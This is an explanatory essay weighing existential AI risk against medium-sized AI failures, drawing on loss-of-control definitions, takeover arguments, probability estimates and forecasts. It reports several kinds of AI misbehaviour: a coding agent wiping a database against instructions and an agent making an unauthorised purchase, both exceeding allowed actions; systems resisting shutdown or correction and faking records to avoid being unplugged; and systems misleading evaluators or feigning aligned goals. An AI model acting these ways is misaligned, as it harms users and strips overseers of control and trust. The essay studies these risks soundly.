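# Existential Safety and Medium-Sized AI Failures: Which Should AI Safety Work On?

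## What counts as an existential, a medium-sized and a small AI failure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The harms it studies range from a shopping assistant spending money without permission to human extinction, and researchers disagree about which of these should get most of their effort. Many think the worst outcomes should come first once AI becomes generally capable. Others reply that AI could also cause disasters on the scale of a pandemic or a long national blackout, and that these need separate work. The debate depends on how researchers define a few terms and how they distinguish large failures from the largest ones.

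### AGI, misalignment and malfunction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, similarly defines AGI in its glossary as a hypothetical system that matches or beats human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

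An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a small laboratory example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot as skilfully as before. They also cite an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but not at answering correctly.

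A malfunction is a failure that does not come from a wrong goal, such as a software fault that makes a program misread a sensor and open the wrong valve. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly and treat misalignment as one kind of malfunction, while some writers say "pure malfunction" for the narrower idea. The narrower idea is the useful one here, because solving misalignment would not fix ordinary software faults.

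### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The concept comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into general use in the early 2000s, used it for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include some futures in which people survive, such as one in which everyone lives under a tyranny that can never be overthrown.

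A global catastrophe is a disaster that sets back civilisation worldwide without ending its prospects. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a phrase from United States law to describe such disasters as ones that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". That phrase alone would also cover extinction, which differs from a global catastrophe because people cannot recover from it.

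Whether humanity can recover is a better test of an existential failure than the number of deaths. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but within a few hundred years the continent had more inhabitants than before. Survivors of such a disaster can rebuild and change whatever let it happen, which nobody can do after an existential catastrophe. The test is clear in principle but hard to apply in advance, because no one knows how large a loss of people, knowledge and institutions a modern civilisation could recover from.

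A medium-sized failure is harm from AI on a national to global scale, amounting to at least roughly a billion dollars or dozens of deaths, from which humanity can recover. The most severe are global catastrophes. Harm below the minimum for a medium-sized failure is a small failure, however bad it is for the people affected.

Existential safety is work meant to prevent existential catastrophe, as distinct from AI safety in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) uses self-driving cars to explain how the two are related. Making these cars safe is AI safety because they endanger individual lives. The technique that makes them safe also serves existential safety if it works on far more powerful systems. But if it stops working on those systems, people may trust it for too long and end up worse off than they would have been without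 it.

Critch and Krueger wrote about extinction rather than global catastrophes because, they argued, extinction is a relatively concrete outcome that nearly everyone agrees would be bad, whereas thinking about future global catastrophes from AI involves much speculation. These are reasons for keeping a technical discussion focused. They do not imply that extinction is more likely or that smaller disasters matter little, and Critch and Krueger expressly declined to argue that existential safety is an overriding ethical priority. Extinction is also concrete only as an end state, since how AI would cause it is at least as speculative as how AI would cause a smaller disaster.

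### Three degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Stix and colleagues found that researchers and lawmakers use the phrase for events of very different sizes, and proposed dividing loss of control into three degrees.

The mildest is deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy for people to stop. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to make no changes, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

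Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps with heavy losses. Most of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found in the literature fall into this category. In one, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline. The AI resists removal, and recovery is slow but successful.

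Strict loss of control is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. Human extinction is the standard case.

These degrees line up roughly with small, medium-sized and existential failures. Stix and colleagues place events among them by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a failure affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the failure from doing further harm, which means both keeping the AI system from taking more harmful actions and interrupting the process it has already started. If an AI system released a virus, for example, people would have to switch off the system and also stop the epidemic. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not include standing the fallen ones back up.

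That footnote is important because persistence concerns whether people can stop a harm, while the line between medium-sized and existential failures concerns whether they can recover from it. People might stop a disaster within a week but find that it had already destroyed too much to rebuild. They might also fail for decades to remove a self-copying program from the internet and suffer little more than annoyance.

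### From dollars to a score

To put numbers on both axes, Stix and colleagues used economic loss. Their reasoning is that disasters which hurt more people, or hurt them worse, generally cost more, as studies of pandemics, wars and hurricanes show, and that disasters which last longer also cost more, as with blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. Where they could, they matched a scenario to a published cost estimate for a similar event. Otherwise they made a rough calculation of their own. They then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

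score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The base-ten logarithm of a number, written log10, is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number, so it is 3 for a thousand and 6 for a million. Stix and colleagues price human extinction at $550 trillion, or 5.5 × 10^14 dollars, which has a logarithm of about 14.74. A loss of one dollar therefore scores 0 and extinction scores 100. Each tenfold increase in loss adds just under 7 points (100 divided by 14.74). A linear scale would not work here, because with extinction at 100, a disaster costing a trillion dollars would score less than 0.2.

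The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided which hazards count as national-level events. The agencies set the threshold at $100 million in direct economic losses for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15, which is 62% of 14.74, so the boundary scores 62.

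The medium range thus fills a little more than the top third of each axis on a chart. It covers losses from $1.4 billion to $550 trillion, a factor of about 390,000. The table applies the formula to losses across this range. The dollar amounts for the blackmail attack, the lockout and the pandemic are assumptions, chosen to show where such events could fall.

| Loss | Score | Event |
|---|---|---|
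| $100 million | 54 | A deviation, though a very expensive one |
| $1.4 billion | 62 | Lower edge of the medium range |
| $2 billion | 63 | An AI agent corrupts the records of several large companies in a blackmail attack |
| $1 trillion | 81 | An AI system locks staff out of hospitals, ports and power stations across a large country for months |
| $100 trillion | 95 | A pandemic from a virus that an AI system helped to design costs about a year of world economic output |
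| $550 trillion | 100 | Human extinction |

The blackmail attack and the pandemic are both "bounded", but the pandemic is 50,000 times as costly. A government could handle the attack with the police, the courts and an insurance market, but nothing comparable exists for the pandemic. A general claim about medium-sized failures, such as that they are likely or that nobody is preparing for them, may therefore be true at one end of the range and false at the other.

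### Where the scale misleads

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so every scenario sits on the diagonal of their chart and the second axis adds no information. An afternoon's market crash caused by automated traders would land on the same point as a computer worm that did equal damage over five years, although the two call for quite different preparations. They acknowledge the shortcut, explaining that the scenarios they drew on seldom include enough detail about persistence for a separate estimate, and they judge the two measures "quasi-equivalent" for the cases they plotted. That may be true of those few cases. Persistence is a sound idea, but nobody has yet measured it separately here.

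Dollars are also a poor measure of deaths. Divided among some eight billion people, $550 trillion is about $69,000 each. US regulators commonly value a life at around $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. At that value, 55 million deaths would cost $550 trillion and score 100, the same as the death of everyone. Dollar losses can also understate a disaster that kills many poor people, since it may destroy little that has a market price. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work might weight each person by the damage to their health, or measure lost wellbeing. Until someone does this, the minimum for a medium-sized failure has to be set in deaths as well as dollars.

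The two-digit scores make both ends of the range look more precise than they are. The lower boundary would have fallen to about 55 if Stix and colleagues had started from the $100 million threshold that the US agencies used for floods and earthquakes and adjusted it for inflation in the same way. A loss of $1.4 billion is also a passing problem for the United States but a national emergency for a small country. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature, and they call their upper boundary illustrative. That boundary puts a dollar value on extinction, but a permanent tyranny might cost far less and still be existential. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Their strict category is therefore narrower in practice than existential catastrophe as Bostrom and Ord understand it.

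Despite this, the scale clearly shows how much failures can vary in severity, from a deleted database to the end of humanity.

### Can people regain control?

Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether the damage must be permanent. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the loss to last. The chapter lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as only one of several features that contribute to making a risk "systemic". The features it lists as essential are a link to the most advanced capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the potential for that impact to spread at scale.

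Read literally, the definition covers Operator's unwanted purchase, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues think the drafters meant something bigger. They point out that the literature contains no concrete loss-of-control scenario this small, but that is weak evidence of what the drafters meant. Their better argument is that the code requires a significant impact on the EU market, and one unauthorised purchase has none. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, is broader still. Its sponsors' list of loss-of-control behaviours begins with a system that acts contrary to its instructions or programming, which covers many ordinary software faults.

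Scientists' definitions are stricter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes advanced AI systems that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report used the same phrase in its 2025 edition. The phrase is ambiguous, because people who see no clear path may still find one. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues changed their chapter on the subject to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", though their glossary keeps the older phrase. The change brings the report closer to the European code, since "extremely costly" clearly covers failures that people manage to end. The lockout of hospitals and ports, which was a doubtful case under the 2025 wording, now counts, while the deleted database still does not.

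Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on the new wording by separating its two cases. Where regaining control is extremely costly, people need plans for containing the system and then disabling it. Where regaining control is impossible, only prevention helps. He adds that the impossible cases might end in a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely, rather than in extinction. He also argues that preparation can move a case from impossible to extremely costly, for instance by giving people a physical means of rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure. If he is right, whether a given failure is medium-sized or existential depends partly on how well society has prepared for it.

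Most of these definitions assume that an AI system has escaped the limits people put on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions this assumption, arguing that people can lose control if AI causes enough disruption, even if no AI system gains any control. For example, a faulty program with no goal of its own could cause such a loss by bringing down a power grid.

The simplest definition of loss of control describes only the relation between people and an AI system, whether or not the loss is permanent. Whether humanity can recover from the result is a separate question. Under this definition, a loss of control can be small, medium-sized or existential, and a malfunction can do medium-sized harm even if nobody loses control of anything for more than an hour.

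The two camps disagree about two claims, which a person can consistently believe together. The first is that when AI is generally capable, safety work should aim to prevent extinction or an equally permanent loss unless someone gives a reason to aim elsewhere. The second is that medium-sized failures deserve separate attention, beyond any protection against them that comes from work on extinction.

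## Why would AGI make extinction the first concern?

The case for putting extinction first is mainly about scale. A fault in one company's braking software can kill only people near the cars that run it, and the company can recall the cars. People who put extinction first think the harm from AGI could reach everyone and that nobody could reverse it. Their argument has five premises.

1. A generally capable AI system can do most human work that consists of thinking and communicating, including scientific research, persuasion and breaking into computers.
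2. Its owners can copy it cheaply and run it faster than people think.
3. One failure can therefore do harm far beyond a single product or sector.
4. Some of these systems will pursue goals that nobody intended, and will resist people who try to correct them or shut them down.
5. Enough such systems could overpower humanity, and the result would be permanent.

If all five claims are true, some failures of AGI would be existential catastrophes. Whether safety work should start with those failures also depends on how likely they are and how much worse extinction is than a disaster people recover from. The claims about copying and speed follow from how computers already work, but those about goals and overpowering humanity are predictions about systems nobody has built.

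### A population of copies

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) calls his version the "second species" argument. Humans control the Earth because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI becomes better than people at the tasks that give humans this control, and pursues goals that conflict with human goals, humanity may become only the second most powerful species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted in a survey of the argument by the research group AI Impacts, calls this reasoning "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as a two-sentence introduction.

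Ngo assumes that AI will be much more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being so. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI system that can do everything a person working remotely at a computer can do, but nothing more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computers that trained it could then run a great many. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

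Suppose, in round numbers, that training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy performs 10^14 calculations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one copy performs about 3.15 × 10^21 calculations in a year. The computing power used for training could therefore run roughly 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that a population of this size would be more than a hundred times as large as the US armed forces and 5 to 10% as large as the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for more computers and more copies.

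The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. In recent years developers have improved their systems partly by having them do much more computing on each task. If a copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as in the example, the population would fall to about three million, which is still a huge workforce but no longer comparable in size to humanity.

Karnofsky asks whether AI systems could defeat people if they attacked, leaving aside why they would. He expects that they could make up for having no bodies by recruiting human allies and operating robots remotely. They could avoid being unplugged by having those allies rent servers, or by faking the records that show a company what its machines are doing. He also argues that AI systems owned by rival companies and governments won't keep one another in check if they cooperate against people. That is true,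 but he takes for granted that systems with different owners, and perhaps different goals, would side with each other.

AGI systems could be fast as well as numerous. In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each week they would do about 200 years of thinking. MIRI grants that they could not develop technology 10,000 times as fast, since experiments take time. But it expects such minds to avoid much of the delay by using simulations, planning carefully, and working with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker tests. No one knows how much delay would remain, but it matters a great deal because people could use that time to notice and respond.

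### Why would AI resist correction?

A hundred million copies of an AGI would cause an economic boom if they did what people wanted. They would threaten humanity only if they pursued other goals and people could not redirect them.

MIRI argues that an AI system useful enough to finish long, complicated tasks in an unpredictable world must keep changing its plans whenever something gets in the way. MIRI compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that adapts to whatever its opponent does and always plays to win. In the real world, such a system would treat human interference as another obstacle, because being switched off or given a new goal would prevent it from reaching its current one. It would also have reason to acquire more money, computers and influence, which help with almost any goal. The system would not need to hate people or have a survival instinct to behave this way.

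Developers could still be safe if they gave the system the right goal, but MIRI thinks they do not know how. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well in training for many reasons. MIRI compares this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes aided survival until people invented junk food. Engineers normally fix such problems by trial and error, but MIRI argues that the first real test would come when a system had the power to take over, and a failed test could kill everyone.

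MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reach a similar conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both claims concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, rather than AGI. MIRI links the two by arguing that AI will not stay at human level for long. It cites the board game Go, in which programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. But Go is a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each immediately, which isn't possible for most scientific and political questions.

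Ngo is less certain. He ranks his premises by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and next most confident that misaligned AGI would gain control of the future. He is less confident that an AGI's goals would be misaligned by default, and least confident that it would pursue long-term, large-scale goals. He worries that his arguments about goals may rely too much on human psychology, though he doubts anyone can reason about general intelligence without drawing on it.

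Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that a system can push reliably towards an outcome without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. A program that tidies a house could consist of a vast number of reflexes, with nothing in it that leads to buying robot factories. If relentless systems are dangerous to use, customers have a reason to buy less relentless ones. Many useful goals are also short-term. For example, a player who cares only about the current timed game of chess does not have time to take over the world.

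Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI system's goals would be fatal. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks terrible, yet image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave out the nose. MIRI has a good reply, which is that people can inspect a generated face but not a goal, and that a system could learn exactly what people value without adopting it as its own aim. Grace allows for that possibility, and says that a system that only pretended to share its developers' goals could have almost any goal. So how well AI learns from examples does not settle the disagreement.

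### Carlsmith's probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith put numbers on the whole argument. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as research and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help them. He estimated the probability of each of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming the claims before it are true.

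| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive to use anyway | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
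| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they show how a careful person reasoned at the time but are a poor guide to the risk today. Among the reviewers who filled in their own numbers, the philosopher David Thorstad got well below one in a million and Soares got above three in four.

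The first four numbers in the table multiply to 13.5%, which is the chance that misaligned AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gave such an event a 60% chance of stopping short of permanent disempowerment. On his 2021 numbers, then, a very costly failure that humanity survives with its future intact had a probability of about 8%, against 5% for an existential catastrophe. Someone can therefore accept every step of the argument for existential risk and still expect the medium-sized failure to be more likely. Existential catastrophe would be more likely if AI systems reliably avoided conflict until they could win, but Carlsmith's estimates don't establish whether they would.

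A small chance of catastrophe can justify a lot of work when the stakes are this high, but Ngo thinks it is misleading to claim that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance is much less than 1%. He writes that most researchers in the field believe the chance is much higher, and that if it were that low, their basic concepts would probably be confused and need fixing before anyone could do useful safety work.

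### Why generality is not the real condition

All these arguments use general intelligence as the point at which the danger begins. Critch and Krueger replace it with a condition they call prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has done so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
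- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them agreed to try.

People might still be able to steer a prepotent system's effects, since Critch and Krueger do not count steering as stopping. Such a system could therefore, in principle, be good for humanity. Critch and Krueger call it misaligned only if it would make human survival impossible, which is narrower than the usual meaning of "misaligned".

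Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that could make a system prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals. Such a system could build whatever else it needed. The second is replication so fast that machines use up the Earth's resources before people can intervene. The third is social skill great enough to get whole nations to hand over their resources. As a precedent, they cite the Holocaust, which one man's speeches did much to bring about during political turmoil.

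Fast replication shows most clearly why a threat doesn't need general intelligence. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself. It only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system and copy itself faster than the body can respond. Likewise, a self-replicating machine could be unstoppable even if it were hopeless at chess, law and conversation.

Generality is not sufficient for prepotence either. An AGI that only answers questions on a few guarded computers, and that its operators can turn off, is not prepotent. Whether an AI is prepotent depends partly on how well people have prepared, as does whether a loss of control is permanent. AGI is still a convenient marker because it would be well on the way to technological autonomy. But a government that waited for AGI before worrying about extinction could overlook a narrow system that replicates too quickly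 for people to stop it.

Critch and Krueger also explain how prepotence could lead to extinction without any intention to kill. People need oxygen, clean water, complex food and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines can work under the sea, in space and on Mars. A system that kept changing the Earth could push one of these conditions out of range in many ways. Each way is unlikely, but together they are a serious danger. Critch and Krueger conclude that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable, much as an arbitrarily chosen planet would be.

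But developers do not choose AI systems arbitrarily. They build them for human customers and test them among people, which should improve the odds somewhat. Critch and Krueger do not estimate the odds, but they accept that the odds depend on how much effort humanity puts into safety.

### Does intelligence bring power?

People often say that humans rule other species because they are more intelligent, and infer that a more intelligent AI would rule humans. Grace's most important objection is that this misreads how humans came to dominate, because a single mind achieves very little without a society behind it. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to what millions of other people, past and present, have discovered, built and organised.

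On this view, we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century, working on it. An AI system would also have to gain power through society, as people do. It might have no right to own property, its earnings might go to its owners, and employers might distrust it. It would be competing with people who have capable but less independent AI tools of their own.

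This argument works well against stories in which one clever program escapes and conquers the world within days. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of copies, which could divide up work and share discoveries as a society does. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, so she thinks her account leaves AI at least as likely to outperform people in the end. On her account, the questions are how much of the world's thinking AI does, how much of that serves goals people didn't intend, and how quickly both amounts grow. If the growth takes decades, people will have long experience of AI systems that try to gain power and fail.

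Grace also tests the argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals, they can do things no individual could, and nobody knows how to make a company care about exactly what humanity cares about. Yet few people expect corporations to end the human race. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who need air and food, can refuse orders, and think at human speed. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then state these differences explicitly. She is right, and stating them makes the argument clearer. AI becomes more dangerous than a corporation only once it can do without human staff, including the people who maintain its power stations and make its chips. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

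### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more broadly against assuming that capability brings power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Developers may improve their methods quickly, but turning them into products takes longer, and people and institutions take longer still to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners had access to electric power for decades before they gained much from it, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

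Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that society can limit an AI system's power without solving alignment, by giving it access only to what it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. They reply that a system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

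Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by pointing out that many people, including some in fields like medicine and law, started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Slow adoption elsewhere would also give little protection if AI companies used their best systems to develop better ones, because that requires no hospital or factory to change. As for the paperclip example, MIRI fears a system that understands its instructions perfectly well and passes every minor test because passing serves its own goal, rather than one that understands poorly.

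In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with several members of the AI Futures Project that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and how soon AI will be able to replace people across nearly all intellectual work, and less about what would follow if it did.

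Tests in 2026 show AI systems close to some of the abilities in the argument and further from others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. AI did worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.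 None of this comes near outperforming the world's scientists combined. Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date, if AGI arrives this century, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

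### From catastrophe to extinction

Suppose that AI does become able to cause a worldwide disaster. Extinction still does not follow, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show by taking the path apart. For disasters that begin with some dangerous AI activity, they list the changes that would have to happen:

1. The activity has serious effects in the real world.
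2. The effects spread widely.
3. People try to intervene and fail.
4. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
5. Survival or recovery also fails.

Each step in the argument from AGI to extinction needs its own evidence. A high score on a science exam is evidence of what a system can do, but not of what its owners let it control or whether people could stop it. The collapse of a power grid would still leave most of humanity alive. People live in many places, some of them depend little on modern infrastructure, and survivors can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill those people too.

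Sienicki and Sienicki express the last step with a formula. Let p be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for civilisation, and let Q be the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of an existential catastrophe is

p × (1 − Q) + r

where r covers existential outcomes that arrive without any such disaster, for example through a gradual loss of human influence. They estimate none of these numbers, but invented ones show how much depends on Q. If p is 10% and Q is 95%, the first part of the formula comes to 0.5%. If Q is only 50%, it comes to 5%. Two people could agree completely about how likely AI is to cause a global disaster and still differ tenfold about extinction.

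The right value of Q depends mostly on whether anything keeps attacking people after the initial disaster. The superintelligence MIRI describes would have a reason to remove survivors who might build a rival to it, and it would go on using land, sunlight and materials that they need. Even if it ignored people entirely, MIRI argues, the heat and waste from its fast-growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. A faulty program that brings down power grids would not keep targeting survivors, and neither would a virus that a terrorist designed with an obedient AI system's help, although the virus could keep spreading by itself.

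The case for putting extinction first depends heavily on the premise that AI will pursue unintended goals and resist correction, and Ngo and Grace have serious doubts about that premise. If such a system gained the upper hand, humanity would have a poor chance of recovering. Without that premise, AGI could still do enormous damage through malfunctions or misuse, but most of those disasters would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

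## How much more does extinction count than a disaster people recover from?

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought extinction would be far worse than even the deadliest war with survivors, because survivors can rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

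His answer depends on the future that extinction would prevent, because the difference in deaths is too small to explain it. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more, an increase of about 1%. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) retells the comparison, saying that humanity would take centuries to recover from the first war but would still have the chance to flourish for billions of years.

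Parfit's answer assumes that the survivors would recover and have a long future worth living, and that it is a great loss if future people never exist. Some philosophers reject the second assumption because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who never exists misses nothing. Thorstad also lists reasons to regret extinction that do not involve counting possible lives, such as the end of every culture and family and of all art and science. These make extinction worse than its death toll alone would make it, though it is hard to say by how much.

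Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a rule for choosing what to work on. He called it Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. He had argued earlier in the essay *Astronomical Waste* that for utilitarians of a certain kind, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Under Maxipok, a pandemic that kills a billion people and leaves the rest able to rebuild is an OK outcome. Someone following the rule strictly would work to prevent such a pandemic only if it made an existential catastrophe more likely.

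Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern. But according to *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), he thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many futures fall in between, a person could do a lot of good by improving the future without making extinction less likely.

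### Counting only the living

If future people do not count, extinction is simply the disaster with the highest possible death toll, and its importance depends on how likely it is compared with smaller disasters.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts of both extinction and disasters people recover from. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, and the rest were experts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say.

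Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe at 2.13%. The median AI expert gave 3% and 12%. The tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe.

Extinction would nearly always meet the definition of a catastrophe too, so the chance of a lesser catastrophe is roughly the second number minus the first, or 1.75% for the superforecasters. With eight billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, while a 1.75% chance of losing at least 800 million people means at least 14 million. The expected deaths are equal if a lesser catastrophe kills about 22% of humanity on average, since 0.38 is 22% of 1.75. The table shows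 the same calculation for the experts and for the tournament's forecasts to 2050.

| Forecast | Extinction | Lesser catastrophe | Expected deaths from extinction | Expected deaths from lesser catastrophe | Average toll at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.70% | 2.4 million | at least 5.6 million | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 1.75% | 30 million | at least 14 million | 22% |
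| AI experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 88 million | at least 31 million | 28% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 9% | 240 million | at least 72 million | 33% |

For someone who cares only about people alive today, then, neither danger clearly comes first. On the superforecasters' numbers to 2050, lesser catastrophes outweigh extinction even at the minimum death toll. The 2050 row matters more than it may seem, because most people alive today will have died of something else by 2100. The superforecasters placed about a third of the century's catastrophe risk before 2050, but only 8% of its extinction risk.

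The calculation is rough because subtracting one median from another does not give a true median, and counting expected deaths leaves out what survivors would suffer. The definitions also exclude any existential catastrophe that most people survive, such as a permanent loss of power to AI.

The tournament's lesser catastrophes are at the very top of the medium range, so they also leave out most medium-sized failures. To count, an event must kill ten per cent of humanity, or 800 million people, which is more than ten times the number killed in the Second World War. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander writes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

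Smaller failures in that range would have to be frequent to compare with extinction, even if we ignore the future. Thirty million expected deaths is equivalent to three disasters this century that kill ten million people each, or 30,000 that kill a thousand each. Whether disasters could be that frequent depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

### How far to trust the forecasts

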